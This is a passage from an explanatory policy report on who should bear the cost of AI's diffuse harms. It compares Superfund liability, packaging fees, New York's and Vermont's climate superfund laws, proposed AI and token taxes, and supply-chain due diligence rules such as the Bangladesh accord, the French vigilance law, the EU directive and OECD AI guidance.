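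The law can make four groups pay to clean up a contaminated site: its current owner or operator, whoever owned or operated it when the waste arrived, companies that arranged for their waste to go there, and hauliers who chose the site. They owe the money even if they were careful and dumping was legal at the time, and the government does not have to show that anyone fell ill. If nobody can divide the damage, one company may have to pay the whole bill and then seek the others' shares from them.

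Courts do sometimes divide the cost of a cleanup among the parties responsible. Two railway companies in Arvin, California, had leased land to a chemical distributor that spilled chemicals both there and on its own plot next door. The railways' land made up 19% of the site, and the distributor had used it for 45% of its time in business. The chemicals spilled there accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. The trial judge multiplied the three figures to get about 6%, added half as much again to allow for error, and charged the railways 9%. The US Supreme Court accepted this in 2009 as a reasonable estimate, although nobody could have measured the railways' true share.

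Most very small contributors pay nothing. In 2002 Congress exempted most parties that had sent a site less than 110 gallons of liquid waste or 200 pounds of solid waste. It also exempted households and many small businesses that had thrown out only ordinary rubbish. A similar threshold for AI would exempt nearly every individual user, and perhaps an accounting firm with forty staff.

Petroleum and chemical companies also paid a Superfund tax to help clean up toxic sites, according to Insurance Journal's *Vermont Defends Its Climate Superfund Law Against Trump Administration Lawsuit* (2026). The money mattered most where the companies responsible had disappeared or gone bankrupt. An oil company owed the tax on each barrel, no matter how well it had handled its own waste. Congress let the tax lapse at the end of 1995, the fund shrank, and ordinary taxpayers covered more of the cost until Congress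 restored the tax in 2021 and 2022.

The liability rules are a poor model for the graduates' case because they depend on identifying who put waste on a particular piece of land. The tax is a better model because it raised money from an industry without linking any company to any site.

### Charging the makers of packaging and electronics

Under extended producer responsibility, companies that sell a product pay to deal with it after customers throw it away. Germany introduced such a scheme for packaging in 1991. Manufacturers and shops set up a joint organisation to collect and recycle used packaging, and each company paid it a fee based on the material and weight of its packaging. Packaging covered by the scheme carried a green dot.

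Suppose a dairy sells ten million yoghurt pots a year, each containing 5 grams of plastic, and the fee is €800 a tonne. The dairy owes €40,000 for its 50 tonnes, and nobody has to find out which pots ended up in a river. If it redesigns the pot to weigh 4 grams, it saves €8,000 a year.

Packaging used by German households and small businesses fell from about 95 kilograms per person in 1991 to about 82 in 1998. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, as manufacturers were already replacing glass and metal with lighter plastic. Total packaging waste in Germany, including industrial packaging, rose by almost a fifth between 2010 and 2018. A fee based on weight gives a dairy a good reason to make each pot lighter but only a weak reason to sell fewer pots.

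European rules on electronic waste similarly require current producers to share, in proportion to their sales, the cost of handling old appliances whose makers may no longer exist. This resembles the market-share rule in *Sindell*, except that nobody has to sue and producers pay even if they have done nothing wrong.

### New York's bill for climate change

New York's Climate Change Superfund Act applies the same approach to greenhouse gases. According to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York's Climate Superfund Act*, a post on a law firm's blog, the state was meant to collect $75 billion over 25 years for infrastructure to cope with climate change. It would charge companies that extract fossil fuels or refine oil and that it held responsible for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases from 2000 through 2024, counting their operations worldwide. Companies with too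 little connection to New York would owe nothing.

Each company would pay according to its share of the emissions. Suppose the companies above the threshold were responsible for 200 billion tons in total, and one of them for 10 billion. That company would owe 5% of the $75 billion, which is $3.75 billion, or $150 million a year. The claim against RWE covered only RWE's fraction of the world's emissions, whereas this formula divides the whole sum among the companies above the threshold.

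The governor signed the law in December 2024, and 22 Republican-led states, several industry groups and the federal government challenged it. On 31 August 2026 Brenda Sannes, the chief federal judge in northern New York, ruled that the state could not enforce it. In 2021 a federal appeals court had stopped New York City from using state law to claim damages from oil companies over worldwide emissions. The state argued that its law was different from the city's claims because it raised money without regulating anyone. Sannes disagreed, reasoning that having to pay compensation can also control how companies behave. According to *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026), she saw "very little daylight" between the law and the city's failed claims.

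Sannes gave separate grounds for domestic and foreign companies. The Clean Air Act lets a state regulate sources within its borders but doesn't let it charge for emissions elsewhere in the country. The Act does not cover foreign emissions, but demanding money from foreign producers would intrude on the federal government's control of foreign affairs. In February 2026, the federal environment agency had withdrawn its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that this did not help New York, because the agency's decision not to regulate gave the state no extra power.

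In the federal government's own case, Judge Kevin Castel reached the same result on 23 September. Jones (2026), in *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*, reports that Castel relied on the same two grounds and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law. The state had been due to bill companies by the end of June 2028.

Neither judge rejected the idea that polluters should pay. The challengers had also objected that it was unfair to charge companies for emissions that were lawful at the time, but Sannes did not decide that question.

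Vermont passed the first law of this kind in 2024, after severe floods in 2023. It also applies to companies above a billion metric tons of emissions, but calculates the total bill differently. A federal court heard two challenges to the law in March 2026 and had not ruled by early September. Gravel2Gavel predicted that attention would shift to that court after the second New York decision. Vermont and New York share a federal appeals court, so the 2021 precedent also binds federal judges in Vermont, unless they decide that it covers only lawsuits, not legislation. The US Supreme Court's decision in the Boulder case could strengthen or weaken that precedent.

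Lawmakers in 11 other states had introduced similar bills by September 2026, and all the bills had failed except New Jersey's, which had stalled. But seven lawmakers from five states told Winters (2026, *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*) that the New York rulings had limited relevance to their states, and most still wanted to pass their own law.

The rulings don't settle whether a state could charge AI labs for lost jobs, because they depend on air pollution law and foreign policy. Even so, if New York billed labs for everything their models did worldwide, the labs could again object that one state was regulating business done elsewhere. A tax on AI services sold to customers in New York would probably be legally safer.

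### Environmental law without the bill

Environmental law also has tools for discovering harm and letting the public object to it. Smuha proposes adapting them to AI's societal harms, meaning setbacks to interests that everyone shares.

She begins by arguing that individual lawsuits protect such interests badly. People may not know that an AI system has affected them, or the effect on each of them may be too small to justify going to court. Others have agreed to the system because they gain from it, even though its wider use harms people who never agreed. Pollution is similar. A single discharge may be harmless, the damage may take years to appear, and it can reach people far from the source.

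Before the authorities in an EU country approve a motorway, they have to assess its likely environmental effects and let the public comment. Smuha would require developers and deployers to carry out similar assessments of AI systems that could affect societal interests, and to publish the results. A public agency would track the effects of AI over time, as the European Environment Agency does for air and water. Everyone would also have the right to get information about the AI systems that public authorities use, comment on planned ones, and challenge decisions that broke the rules, without first having to prove personal harm.

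The monitoring agency would help most in the graduates' case, because the graduates don't know that the jobs they would have had ever existed. It could track junior hiring in each occupation and compare firms that bought AI with firms that did not. Impact assessments would help less, because the accounting firm could truthfully report that losing two posts makes no difference to the profession if it had to assess only its own software purchase. An assessment would have to cover the product or the whole occupation to detect the harm.

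Smuha admits that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, though researchers can break it into parts and track those. She also warns against treating a problem as specific to AI when it isn't. For example, a register of traineeships would be useful whatever caused the traineeships to disappear.

Jun-E Tan thinks Smuha does not distinguish societal harm clearly enough from the sum of harms to individuals. Tan would define societal harm as damage to relationships between people, which includes a decline in trust between readers and publishers but not the graduates' lost income. An agency that counted only false statements and missing jobs would therefore overlook part of what Smuha wants to protect.

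In 2021, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Smuha objected that it gave citizens no way to complain to the authorities. The final Act of 2024 lets anyone complain about a suspected breach and requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. But it treats most office software as low-risk, so neither provision would do much about junior accounting jobs.

### Matching a tax to a harm

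A tax can discourage an activity, compensate people who lose from it, or pay for regulators to supervise it. Faivre and Cen argue that lawmakers have to choose among these purposes before deciding what to tax. A tax meant to discourage an activity should target it as directly as possible. If lawmakers mainly want to share the gains, they can tax profits, even though a profit tax does not distinguish between harmful and harmless uses.

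The table sets out some of the combinations that Faivre and Cen discuss.

| Harm | Purpose | What to tax | Who owes the tax | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher power and water bills near data centres | Reduce use and pay for upgrades | Electricity and water | Data-centre operator | The same gallon matters more in a dry region |
| Less payroll tax as AI replaces staff | Replace the lost revenue | Purchases of AI services | Business customer | Also taxes AI that helps staff do their jobs |
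| Unpaid use of creative work in training | Compensate creators | Profits from generative AI, with credits for paying creators | Lab | Without the credits, labs have no reason to change |
| Widespread harms that nobody can trace, such as false text | Raise money for oversight | Unusually high profits | Largest labs | Treats good and bad uses alike |

Paying according to contribution fits electricity most closely. Utilities build power lines and plants for the demand they expect from data centres, and if the demand does not appear, households may have to pay for the unused capacity. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. The charge is tied to reserving capacity, the decision that creates the cost, and collecting it requires only the information from a meter and a contract. Virginia's lawmakers have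 approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

AI's effects on jobs and information can't be metered, and it is hard even to say which companies should count as AI companies. For example, it is unclear whether a bookkeeping company that adapts a lab's model for its own product is a developer. Faivre and Cen expect companies to relabel or reorganise themselves to stay outside any technical definition. They consider going by a company's own advertising instead, because a company that sells its product as AI would have trouble convincing the tax office that it is something else.

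They think some harms should not have a price. A tax on discrimination would imply that a company may discriminate as long as it pays.

### Three proposals for workers

In the late summer of 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee proposed taxing major AI companies on tokens, the words or pieces of words that their models read and write. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, a company would owe the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies. These rates would increase as unemployment rises above 5%. The money would create jobs in fields such as house building, child care and care for the elderly.

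For a company that sells all its tokens at full price, 3% of revenue is more than 2% of the tokens' value. The token tax would therefore matter only if the tokens were worth at least 1.5 times the revenue, which could happen at a company that gives many of them away or uses them itself.

Linking the tax rate to unemployment has the advantage of keeping the tax low if the feared job losses never come. But unemployment is a poor measure of the harm researchers have found so far. Junior openings in exposed occupations could keep shrinking while the national unemployment rate stayed below 5%, because many affected people would take other jobs. The tax would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI.

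Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies would pay in shares to a public fund, so Americans would own part of each company. If those shares were worth $200 billion, they would come to about $590 for each of roughly 340 million people. The fund would have little to pay out at first unless the companies paid dividends or it sold some shares.

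A one-time tax would not raise the price of the accounting firm's software, so it would not affect hiring. Its main advantage is that the fund would gain the most if AI companies became extremely profitable, which may also be when workers lose the most. If AI turned out to be less important, the fund would earn less, but fewer people would need help. However, investors might expect the tax to be repeated and put less money into AI companies.

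Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes insuring workers against AI's disruption of the labour market. An earlier American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition paid workers aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A bookkeeper of that age who had earned $48,000 and now earned $36,000 in a warehouse would have received $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. If AI insurance were offered on the same terms and 300,000 people a year qualified for the full $10,000, it would cost $3 billion, which a 3% tax on $100 billion of AI sales would cover.

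Insurance based on lost wages would not help the two graduates, because they never had those wages. The scheme would also need a payment for people entering the labour market, perhaps a subsidy to firms for each trainee they take on.

### Who pays for a taxed token

Suppose a lab sells tokens for $5 per million. As in the earlier example, the accounting firm can hire a trainee for $50,000 a year or buy software that does the same work for $48,000. Suppose the software uses 400 million tokens a year, so its supplier pays the lab $2,000.

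A tax of 2% on the tokens comes to $40. Even if the supplier passes on all of it, the software is still $1,960 cheaper than the trainee. If the supplier also counted as a major AI company and owed 3% of the $48,000 it charges, that tax would be $1,440, still too little to change the firm's decision. A token tax alone would have to double the price of tokens to make the two options cost the same. The rates in the bill could raise useful sums, but they would save few jobs like the trainee's.

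Now suppose lawmakers choose a flat charge of $1 per million tokens and make labs send the money to the tax office. The labs will try to raise their prices. How far they succeed depends on how easily buyers can cut back compared with how easily labs can sell less. For a small tax,

buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where an elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers bear three-quarters of the tax. The price rises from $5 to $5.75, the labs keep $4.75, and the number of tokens sold falls by about 15%.

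If the bookkeeping software still uses 400 million tokens, the government collects $400, of which the lab bears $100 and the supplier $300. The supplier can add its $300 to the accounting firm's bill, and the firm can recover it by charging each of its thousand clients 30 cents more. Clients who may never have used AI then bear most of a tax that the law places on labs. Making the supplier send the money to the tax office instead would not change the outcome, because the lab and the supplier would account for the tax when they negotiated the price.

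Faivre and Cen point out that this is not always a defect, since a tax discourages use by raising prices. It is a defect if the aim was to take money from the labs. A tax on exceptional profits suits that aim better because it gives a lab no reason to raise its prices.

### A tonne is not a token

A government that wants to tax carbon dioxide at the cost of its damage needs to know how many tonnes each company emits and how much harm a tonne does. The harm per tonne is disputed. The US Environmental Protection Agency put it at about $190 in 2023, nearly four times the figure the government had used two years before. At $190 a tonne, the tax on a query that causes a tenth of a gram of carbon dioxide would be about two thousandths of a cent.

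No comparable figure exists for a token's effect on jobs because, unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, a token can help as well as harm. Suppose a million tokens cost society $2 when they replace trainees' work and bring a benefit of $2 when they help trainees learn. If firms use equal numbers of tokens for each purpose, the average harm is zero, which suggests a tax of zero. A tax of $1 per million would be half of what it should be for the harmful tokens and would penalise firms for using the helpful ones.

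A token tax also differs from a carbon tax because greater efficiency can lower it without reducing the harm. If a lab's next model does a trainee's work with half the tokens, the lab pays half the tax but the trainee is still out of work, whereas a power station that produces the same electricity with half the carbon pays half the tax and does half the damage. A tax based on the price of tokens would also shrink when prices fall. If the price fell by 90%, the $40 tax on the accounting software would fall to $4, even though cheaper tokens would make it more tempting to replace staff.

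The mismatch is even larger for information pollution. The publisher who posts 10,000 unchecked articles about sick rabbits wastes 500 hours of readers' time, a loss of $10,000 if their time is worth $20 an hour. If each article takes 1,000 tokens, the publisher buys 10 million tokens for $50, and a 2% tax adds $1. To cover the damage, the tax would have to be $1,000 per million tokens, or 200 times the price, and everyone who used AI for something useful would have to pay it too. A search engine that refused to rank unchecked pages would do far more good.

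Taxing AI companies to help displaced workers can still be fair without a common unit. The Superfund tax on oil did not measure the harm done by each barrel either. But calling such a tax "paying according to contribution" is misleading when nobody knows how much each company contributed. The better reasons for charging large labs are the benefit and ability principles from the previous section: they gain from the change and can afford to help. For carbon, electricity and water, by contrast, a company can pay roughly according to its contribution.

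### Moving abroad and giving up benefits

If one country taxes data centres, labs can train and run their models in another. The first country then loses the tax and the investment, and the electricity use may move to a place with dirtier power. Packaging fees largely avoid this problem because producers owe them in the country where they sell the packaged goods, wherever the packaging was made. A tax on purchases of AI services would work the same way, and Faivre and Cen note that many governments already collect sales taxes on digital services from sellers abroad.

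A tax on purchases also has gaps. It does not cover the computing that a lab uses to train a model before selling anything. It also gives large companies a reason to run models on their own machines, which is easier when developers publish models for anyone to download. A small accounting firm probably would not bother to avoid a few hundred dollars of tax, but a bank with a billion-dollar AI budget might. Taxing the electricity that data centres use would close some of these gaps, but it would make relocation attractive again.

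Faivre and Cen also worry that taxes could slow the spread of a technology that may raise productivity and living standards. Under the flat charge of $1 per million tokens, labs sell 850,000 tokens for every million they used to sell, so the government collects 85 cents. The immediate loss is what buyers and sellers would have gained from the other 150,000 tokens, which is about half of 15 cents, or 7.5 cents. Society is better off if the abandoned uses were mostly spam, but the loss is larger than 7.5 cents if they were mostly hospitals summarising patients' notes, because patients benefited too.

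The loss from slower progress could be much larger than this, but nobody can calculate it. A tax on AI should also be compared with other taxes, because a government that doesn't tax AI has to raise the money for retraining somewhere else. Payroll taxes already make trainees more expensive than software. Lowering the tax on junior wages would help the graduates more directly than making every token more expensive, and it wouldn't slow the use of AI in hospitals.

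### Whether payment buys permission

Companies may treat a tax on a harm as the price of continuing to cause it. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran an experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. About twice as many parents then came late, apparently because they saw lateness as a service they could buy. Parents kept coming late at the higher rate after the fines ended.

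The worry matters less where the activity was already permissible. The accounting firm was free to buy the software before the tax, so paying it gives the firm no new permission. If the money helps graduates retrain, they are better off than if the firm had paid nothing. But the partners might have felt some obligation to keep training beginners, and they may feel it less once they have paid, even if the tax is only $40 for a firm with forty staff.

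The worry is much more serious when the conduct is wrong. The publisher of 10,000 unchecked articles should check them or take them down, and paying an extra dollar for the tokens is no substitute. A rule against such conduct, or a penalty that clearly marks it as wrong, is better than a tax.

On Young's view, payment alone may not be enough either. A levy can help change an unjust process if the money pays for better training or social insurance, but paying it does not excuse a lab from its other responsibilities. Faivre and Cen expect AI companies to lobby for narrow definitions and generous exemptions, and those companies are better organised than the workers, creators and households who would benefit from the levy. A lab that paid the levy while campaigning to weaken it would still be helping to preserve the unjust process.

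## The supply-chain precedent: a duty to look and to act

A company can pay a levy without learning anything about the harm it is meant to address. Clothing brands have come under a more demanding duty, called due diligence. They must continually look for harms connected with their business, including in factories they don't own, act on what they find, and report.

### Answering for other people's factories

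In the early 1990s Nike owned almost none of the factories that made its shoes. Contractors in Indonesia and other countries ran them. When journalists and activists reported poverty wages and abuse in these factories, Nike's managers replied that the company designed and marketed shoes but did not make them. This was a good defence against liability, since the contractors had hired the workers and broken the labour laws.

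The activists did not accept it. They organised boycotts, and American students occupied university offices to demand decent conditions in the factories that made their college sweatshirts. In 1998 Nike's chairman, Phil Knight, admitted that people had come to associate Nike's products with "slave wages" and forced overtime. He promised to raise the minimum age in suppliers' factories and to let outside groups help monitor them. In 2005 Nike published a list of its suppliers' factories.

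Young took this movement as the model case for her view of shared responsibility. She thought abusive managers deserved blame, but that blaming them was not enough, because a manager who paid more could lose the next order to a cheaper factory, and a government that enforced its labour laws could lose the industry to a neighbouring country. The activists involved students and shoppers, who had wronged nobody but whose purchases connected them to the workers.

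### Causing, contributing and being linked

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed a standard for companies that rests on a similar idea. Under the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms. They should also try to prevent harms directly linked to their products or services through a business relationship, even if they have not contributed to them. Ruggie, the political scientist who drafted the principles, stresses that each kind of involvement carries a different responsibility (2016).

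| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causing | A brand locks the fire exits in its own factory | Stop, and put the harm right |
| Contributing | A brand changes an order at the last minute but keeps the deadline, so the supplier forces its staff to work all night | Stop its own part, press the supplier to change, and help put the harm right |
| Directly linked | A supplier breaks its contract by sending embroidery out to children who work at home | Press the supplier to stop |

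The principles call a company's ability to change another party's conduct "leverage". A brand that has too little should try to get more, perhaps by working with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account whether this would leave the workers worse off.

Direct linkage goes furthest beyond the liability model, because a brand can have a duty to try to stop the children's work even if it did nothing to bring it about, though it doesn't owe the children compensation. A company's position can also change. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes a company that buys labelled images to train a skin-cancer detector. The supplier's workers suffer mentally from looking at graphic pictures and get no support. The buyer is at first only linked to that harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to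 it.

### The accord after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 an eight-storey building called Rana Plaza collapsed near Dhaka, Bangladesh, killing more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before. A bank in the building sent its staff home, but managers of the garment factories upstairs ordered their workers back in. Auditors had checked at least two of those factories under a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structure.

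Within weeks, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. About 200 brands eventually joined the accord, which covered around 1,600 factories with some two million workers. Independent engineers inspected each factory and published their reports. The owner had to make the repairs, and the brands had to make sure the owner could afford them, for instance through loans or better prices. Brands also had to stop buying from any factory that refused. If a brand broke these promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

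By 2018 the factories had completed well over 80% of the repairs identified in the first inspections, though most had missed their original deadlines. Two global union federations had used the arbitration clause against two brands. One brand settled for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

The accord also had gaps. It covered only factories that supplied its members, and several large North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, set up a separate scheme in which unions had no such power. The accord did not deal with wages, and its inspections left out boilers. In 2017 a boiler explosion in a factory killed at least ten people. Brands also kept bargaining hard. The labour researcher Mark Anner calculated that the price they paid for Bangladeshi cotton trousers fell by about 13% in the years after the collapse. A brand that wants both safer buildings and lower prices may be contributing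 to one harm while it repairs another.

### The French law in court

The accord dealt with one kind of danger in one country. In 2017 France passed a much broader law, which applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Each company must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan". Under the plan, the company must map the risks to people and the environment in its own group and among its regular suppliers and subcontractors, act on those risks, give people a way to report them, and track the results.

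If a company fails to do this, a group with a legitimate interest, such as a union, can give it formal notice and three months later ask a court to order it to comply. Victims can also claim damages, but they must prove fault and causation under the ordinary rules, so they face many of the difficulties that defeated the accounting graduate's lawsuit. The original text also included fines, but France's Constitutional Council struck them out because the duties were too vague to justify punishing a breach.

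Campaigners brought the first case in 2019, against the oil company Total over a project in Uganda and Tanzania. The parties argued about procedure for more than three years, and in 2023 a judge declared the claims inadmissible because they had changed since the formal notice. That December, a court gave the first judgment on the substance of a plan, ruling against the postal company La Poste. A union had accused La Poste's subcontractors of employing undocumented workers. The court found the company's map of risks too general to show where it needed to act. It ordered La Poste to produce a more precise map and a way of assessing subcontractors based on that map, but declined to impose the specific measures the union wanted. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2025. Under this approach, judges will check whether a company has looked properly for risks, but they are reluctant to decide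 what it should then do about them.

### What remains of the EU directive

The EU adopted a due diligence directive in 2024, then cut it back with Directive 2026/470, dated 24 February 2026, before any company had to comply.

| | 2024 directive | After the 2026 revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
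| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million in EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion |
| Civil liability | An EU-wide rule | Left to national law |
| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Dropped |
| First companies have to comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |

The research group SOMO counted 2,907 companies above the new thresholds, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The revision removed about 70% of the companies that had been in scope.

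The change to civil liability may matter even more. According to EAPIL's *EP's First Reading on the Proposal* (2025), the deleted rule made companies liable for intentional or negligent breaches of their duties, unless only their business partners had caused the damage. Suppose a Bangladeshi seamstress loses a hand because a European brand carelessly ignored reports about a machine. The 2024 text would have required every member state to let her claim compensation from the brand. Now she can claim only if the national law governing her case makes the brand liable. If it does, she must receive full compensation, but not punitive damages.

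The revision also removed a requirement that the liability rules apply even when foreign law governs a case. European courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage happened, so the seamstress's claim might depend on the law of Bangladesh. Member states may still choose to apply their own liability rules in such cases. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* says that businesses "will be liable at a national level". This overstates the directive, which guarantees compensation only where national law already imposes liability.

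The directive would cover an American lab with more than €1.5 billion in EU sales, however few people it employed. But its duties mainly concern suppliers. On the customer side, they extend only to partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company. The lab would have to look into the conditions of people who label its training data, but not into the loss of traineeships at accounting firms.

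Member states have limited room to fill that gap, because the revision bars them from adding general due diligence duties that differ from the directive's core rules. It makes an exception for rules about specific products, services or situations. A country could perhaps use this exception to make labs examine how bookkeeping software affects junior jobs, but not to regulate due diligence across the whole AI sector.

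### Risk assessments in AI law

Technology companies already have a duty to look and to act under two other European laws. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, take steps to reduce them and submit to an independent audit. Under the AI Act, labs must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

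The Digital Services Act covers some of the decline in shared information. Hacker and colleagues list its four categories of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health and minors, and gender-based violence. They suggest that AI summaries in search engines could create a systemic risk of misinformation. A slow loss of variety might also count as a systemic risk, since the fundamental rights include freedom of information. The small sites that publish most of the new AI text have no duty to look for these risks and act on them, but the search engine that ranks them does. If unchecked pages about sick rabbits push a good guide down the results, the ranking is the right place to intervene.

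The AI Act is less likely to cover such harms. Labs can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code's procedure for identifying risks extends beyond these four, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that labs will use it to examine discrimination or false information.

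The list also omits harm to jobs. Yet a collapse in junior hiring would fairly easily meet one part of the Act's definition, which requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the EU market. Hacker and colleagues criticise this condition because it fits harms such as discrimination poorly.

The harder condition to meet is that the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues conclude, with regret, that this excludes a risk that is about as high with older models. Older models can match invoices to payments, so the loss of that work would probably not count. If only the newest models could do a junior accountant's whole job, a lab would have more reason to treat the effect on hiring as a systemic risk. Even then, it could probably follow the code without studying employment, as long as it dealt with the four named risks.

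### Which contributions count

The OECD's voluntary AI guidance covers customers as well as suppliers. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* dates it to 19 February 2026. The guidance builds on the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies. Under the 2023 version of those guidelines, a company can contribute to harm done by the people who use its products, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*.

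One of its examples is a company that sells software for monitoring staff. The software can flag frequent negative remarks about the employer and lacks sufficient safeguards. A customer with a record of illegal union busting uses it to identify organisers and then dismisses them. The seller has contributed to the harm because the product's intended use was likely to cause harm and the customer's record made that more likely. In a second version, a university says it wants the software for a study but secretly uses it to monitor its own employees. The seller has not contributed to this harm because it had no reason to foresee the misuse.

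The accounting firm's purchase fits neither version. The lab foresees what the firm will do with its model, but the firm breaks no rule. The OECD also counts only substantial contributions, not "minor or trivial" ones, which seems to excuse the firm for leaving two posts unfilled. The lab can be directly linked to the harm through the firm only if the firm is doing something harmful. Anyone who examined the lab's customers one at a time would reach the same result each time and conclude that the lab had no part in the harm.

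But under the guidance, a company also contributes to a harm if its activities cause that harm in combination with those of others. Suppose 10,000 traineeships disappear and one lab's models do the trainees' work in 4,000 of those cases. The lab's part is not trivial, even though each customer's is. The scale can therefore apply to diffuse harms, as long as whoever uses it adds up the effects across all the lab's customers before judging whether the lab's contribution is substantial. A few large labs would then count as contributors, but the accounting firm would not.

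Trade unions wanted the guidance to be more specific about work. Its introduction favours AI that supplements human work over AI that would "automate it away", but the OECD describes its approach as "risk-agnostic", meaning that each company has to identify its own main risks. TUAC, the unions' advisory body at the OECD, argues in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* that the result is little more than a collection of widely available information. The guidance's monitoring example does concern the risks that workplace AI poses to workers, so TUAC overstates its case when it says the guidance makes no reference to them. But neither that example nor the one about image labellers concerns lost jobs, and a company could easily overlook job losses if no one has told it to look for them.

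### Inspecting a million customers

A brand can send an inspector to check whether a factory locks its fire exits, but an inspector who visited the accounting firm would see forty people at their desks and find nothing wrong.

AI labs can also have far more customers than a brand has suppliers. One inspector could spend a day with each of a brand's 200 suppliers within a year, but would need more than 4,000 years to do the same for a lab with a million business customers. The OECD accepts that the maker of a general-purpose system may be linked to harm through thousands of business relationships, and recommends first identifying the general areas where the risk is greatest. For effects on jobs, that could mean studying ten heavily affected occupations instead of a million firms.

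In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call a further obstacle the accountability horizon. A company in a chain of software services usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with in turn, but little beyond that. The lab knows the software company that built its model into a bookkeeping package, and may know that accounting firms buy the package, but it has no way of knowing who would have applied for the traineeships. Cobbe and colleagues add that providers make few checks, if any, on their customers' identities or intentions. Outsiders cannot easily trace these links either, because, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes, researchers have done little to document which organisations depend on which.

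Some of this ignorance is a choice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies in the chain keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial secrets. Labs can also see some things that brands cannot, because every request passes through a lab's computers when customers use its model as an online service. Cobbe and colleagues point out that large providers already study customers' data to improve their products. A lab that can do this can also tell labour economists where to look, as Anthropic does with its published index.

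The brand's buying policy is a closer parallel to the lab's position. A brand that demands lower prices from all its suppliers doesn't need to visit them to foresee that some will cut wages or skip repairs. Similarly, a lab that advertises its model as a replacement for junior staff can foresee, without inspecting its customers, that there will be fewer junior jobs. The lab can examine and change its own advertising, prices and product design.

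A lab has less leverage over its customers' decisions. A brand can insist on unlocked exits because every factory should have them, but nobody can say how many trainees a particular accounting firm should employ, and few people would want a handful of labs to decide. A firm that disliked a lab's conditions could also switch to a competitor. The brands in Bangladesh reduced that problem by signing the accord together. The leading labs are few enough to do the same, and the OECD says that responsible-conduct initiatives among competitors don't typically break competition law. But an agreement to limit what their products can do, or to raise prices, could well break it.

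### When looking becomes paperwork

Critics of due diligence fear that companies will produce documents and change nothing. The worst example is Rana Plaza, where auditors had visited factories before the building collapsed. More systematic evidence comes from a 2007 study of Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries, in which Richard Locke and colleagues found that monitoring alone had achieved only limited results.

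Critics of AI rules make the same complaint. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, warns that companies could use the OECD's guidance as "yet another PR tool". Hacker and colleagues cite scholars who say the AI Act's systemic-risk duties may be "risk theatre", giving an appearance of control while the risks remain poorly defined. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, is milder in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It is disappointed that the guidance does not identify AI's risks to people and the environment, but still finds it useful.

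The EU revised its directive partly to reduce paperwork, and some of the changes are sensible. A large company should no longer send long questionnaires to every small supplier, and can concentrate on the areas where severe harm is most likely. But it now chooses those areas using only information that is reasonably available to it, which will usually rule out asking its business partners. If it misses a harm as a result, it faces no penalty under the directive as long as it followed the procedure. Some protection of this kind is fair, because no company can find every harm. But the protection is risky for diffuse harms, because the evidence is scattered among other people and a company that relies on the information it already has will seldom find it.

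The accord achieved more than the audits before it largely because outsiders could check the results. An engineer could see whether a factory had installed a fire door, the report was public, and a union could take the brand to arbitration. Outsiders could check some of AI's effects on shared information in a similar way. For example, independent researchers could sample a search engine's top results each year and count how many give wrong advice about sick rabbits, and a regulator could demand improvement if the number kept rising.

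Effects on jobs are harder to measure. An auditor could confirm a lab's figures on how much bookkeeping its customers hand over to AI, but those figures alone can't show how many traineeships have disappeared. Unless someone combines them with payroll records, a lab's annual report on employment could be accurate and audited but still of no use to the graduates.

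## Dividing the duties among labs, deployers, users and governments

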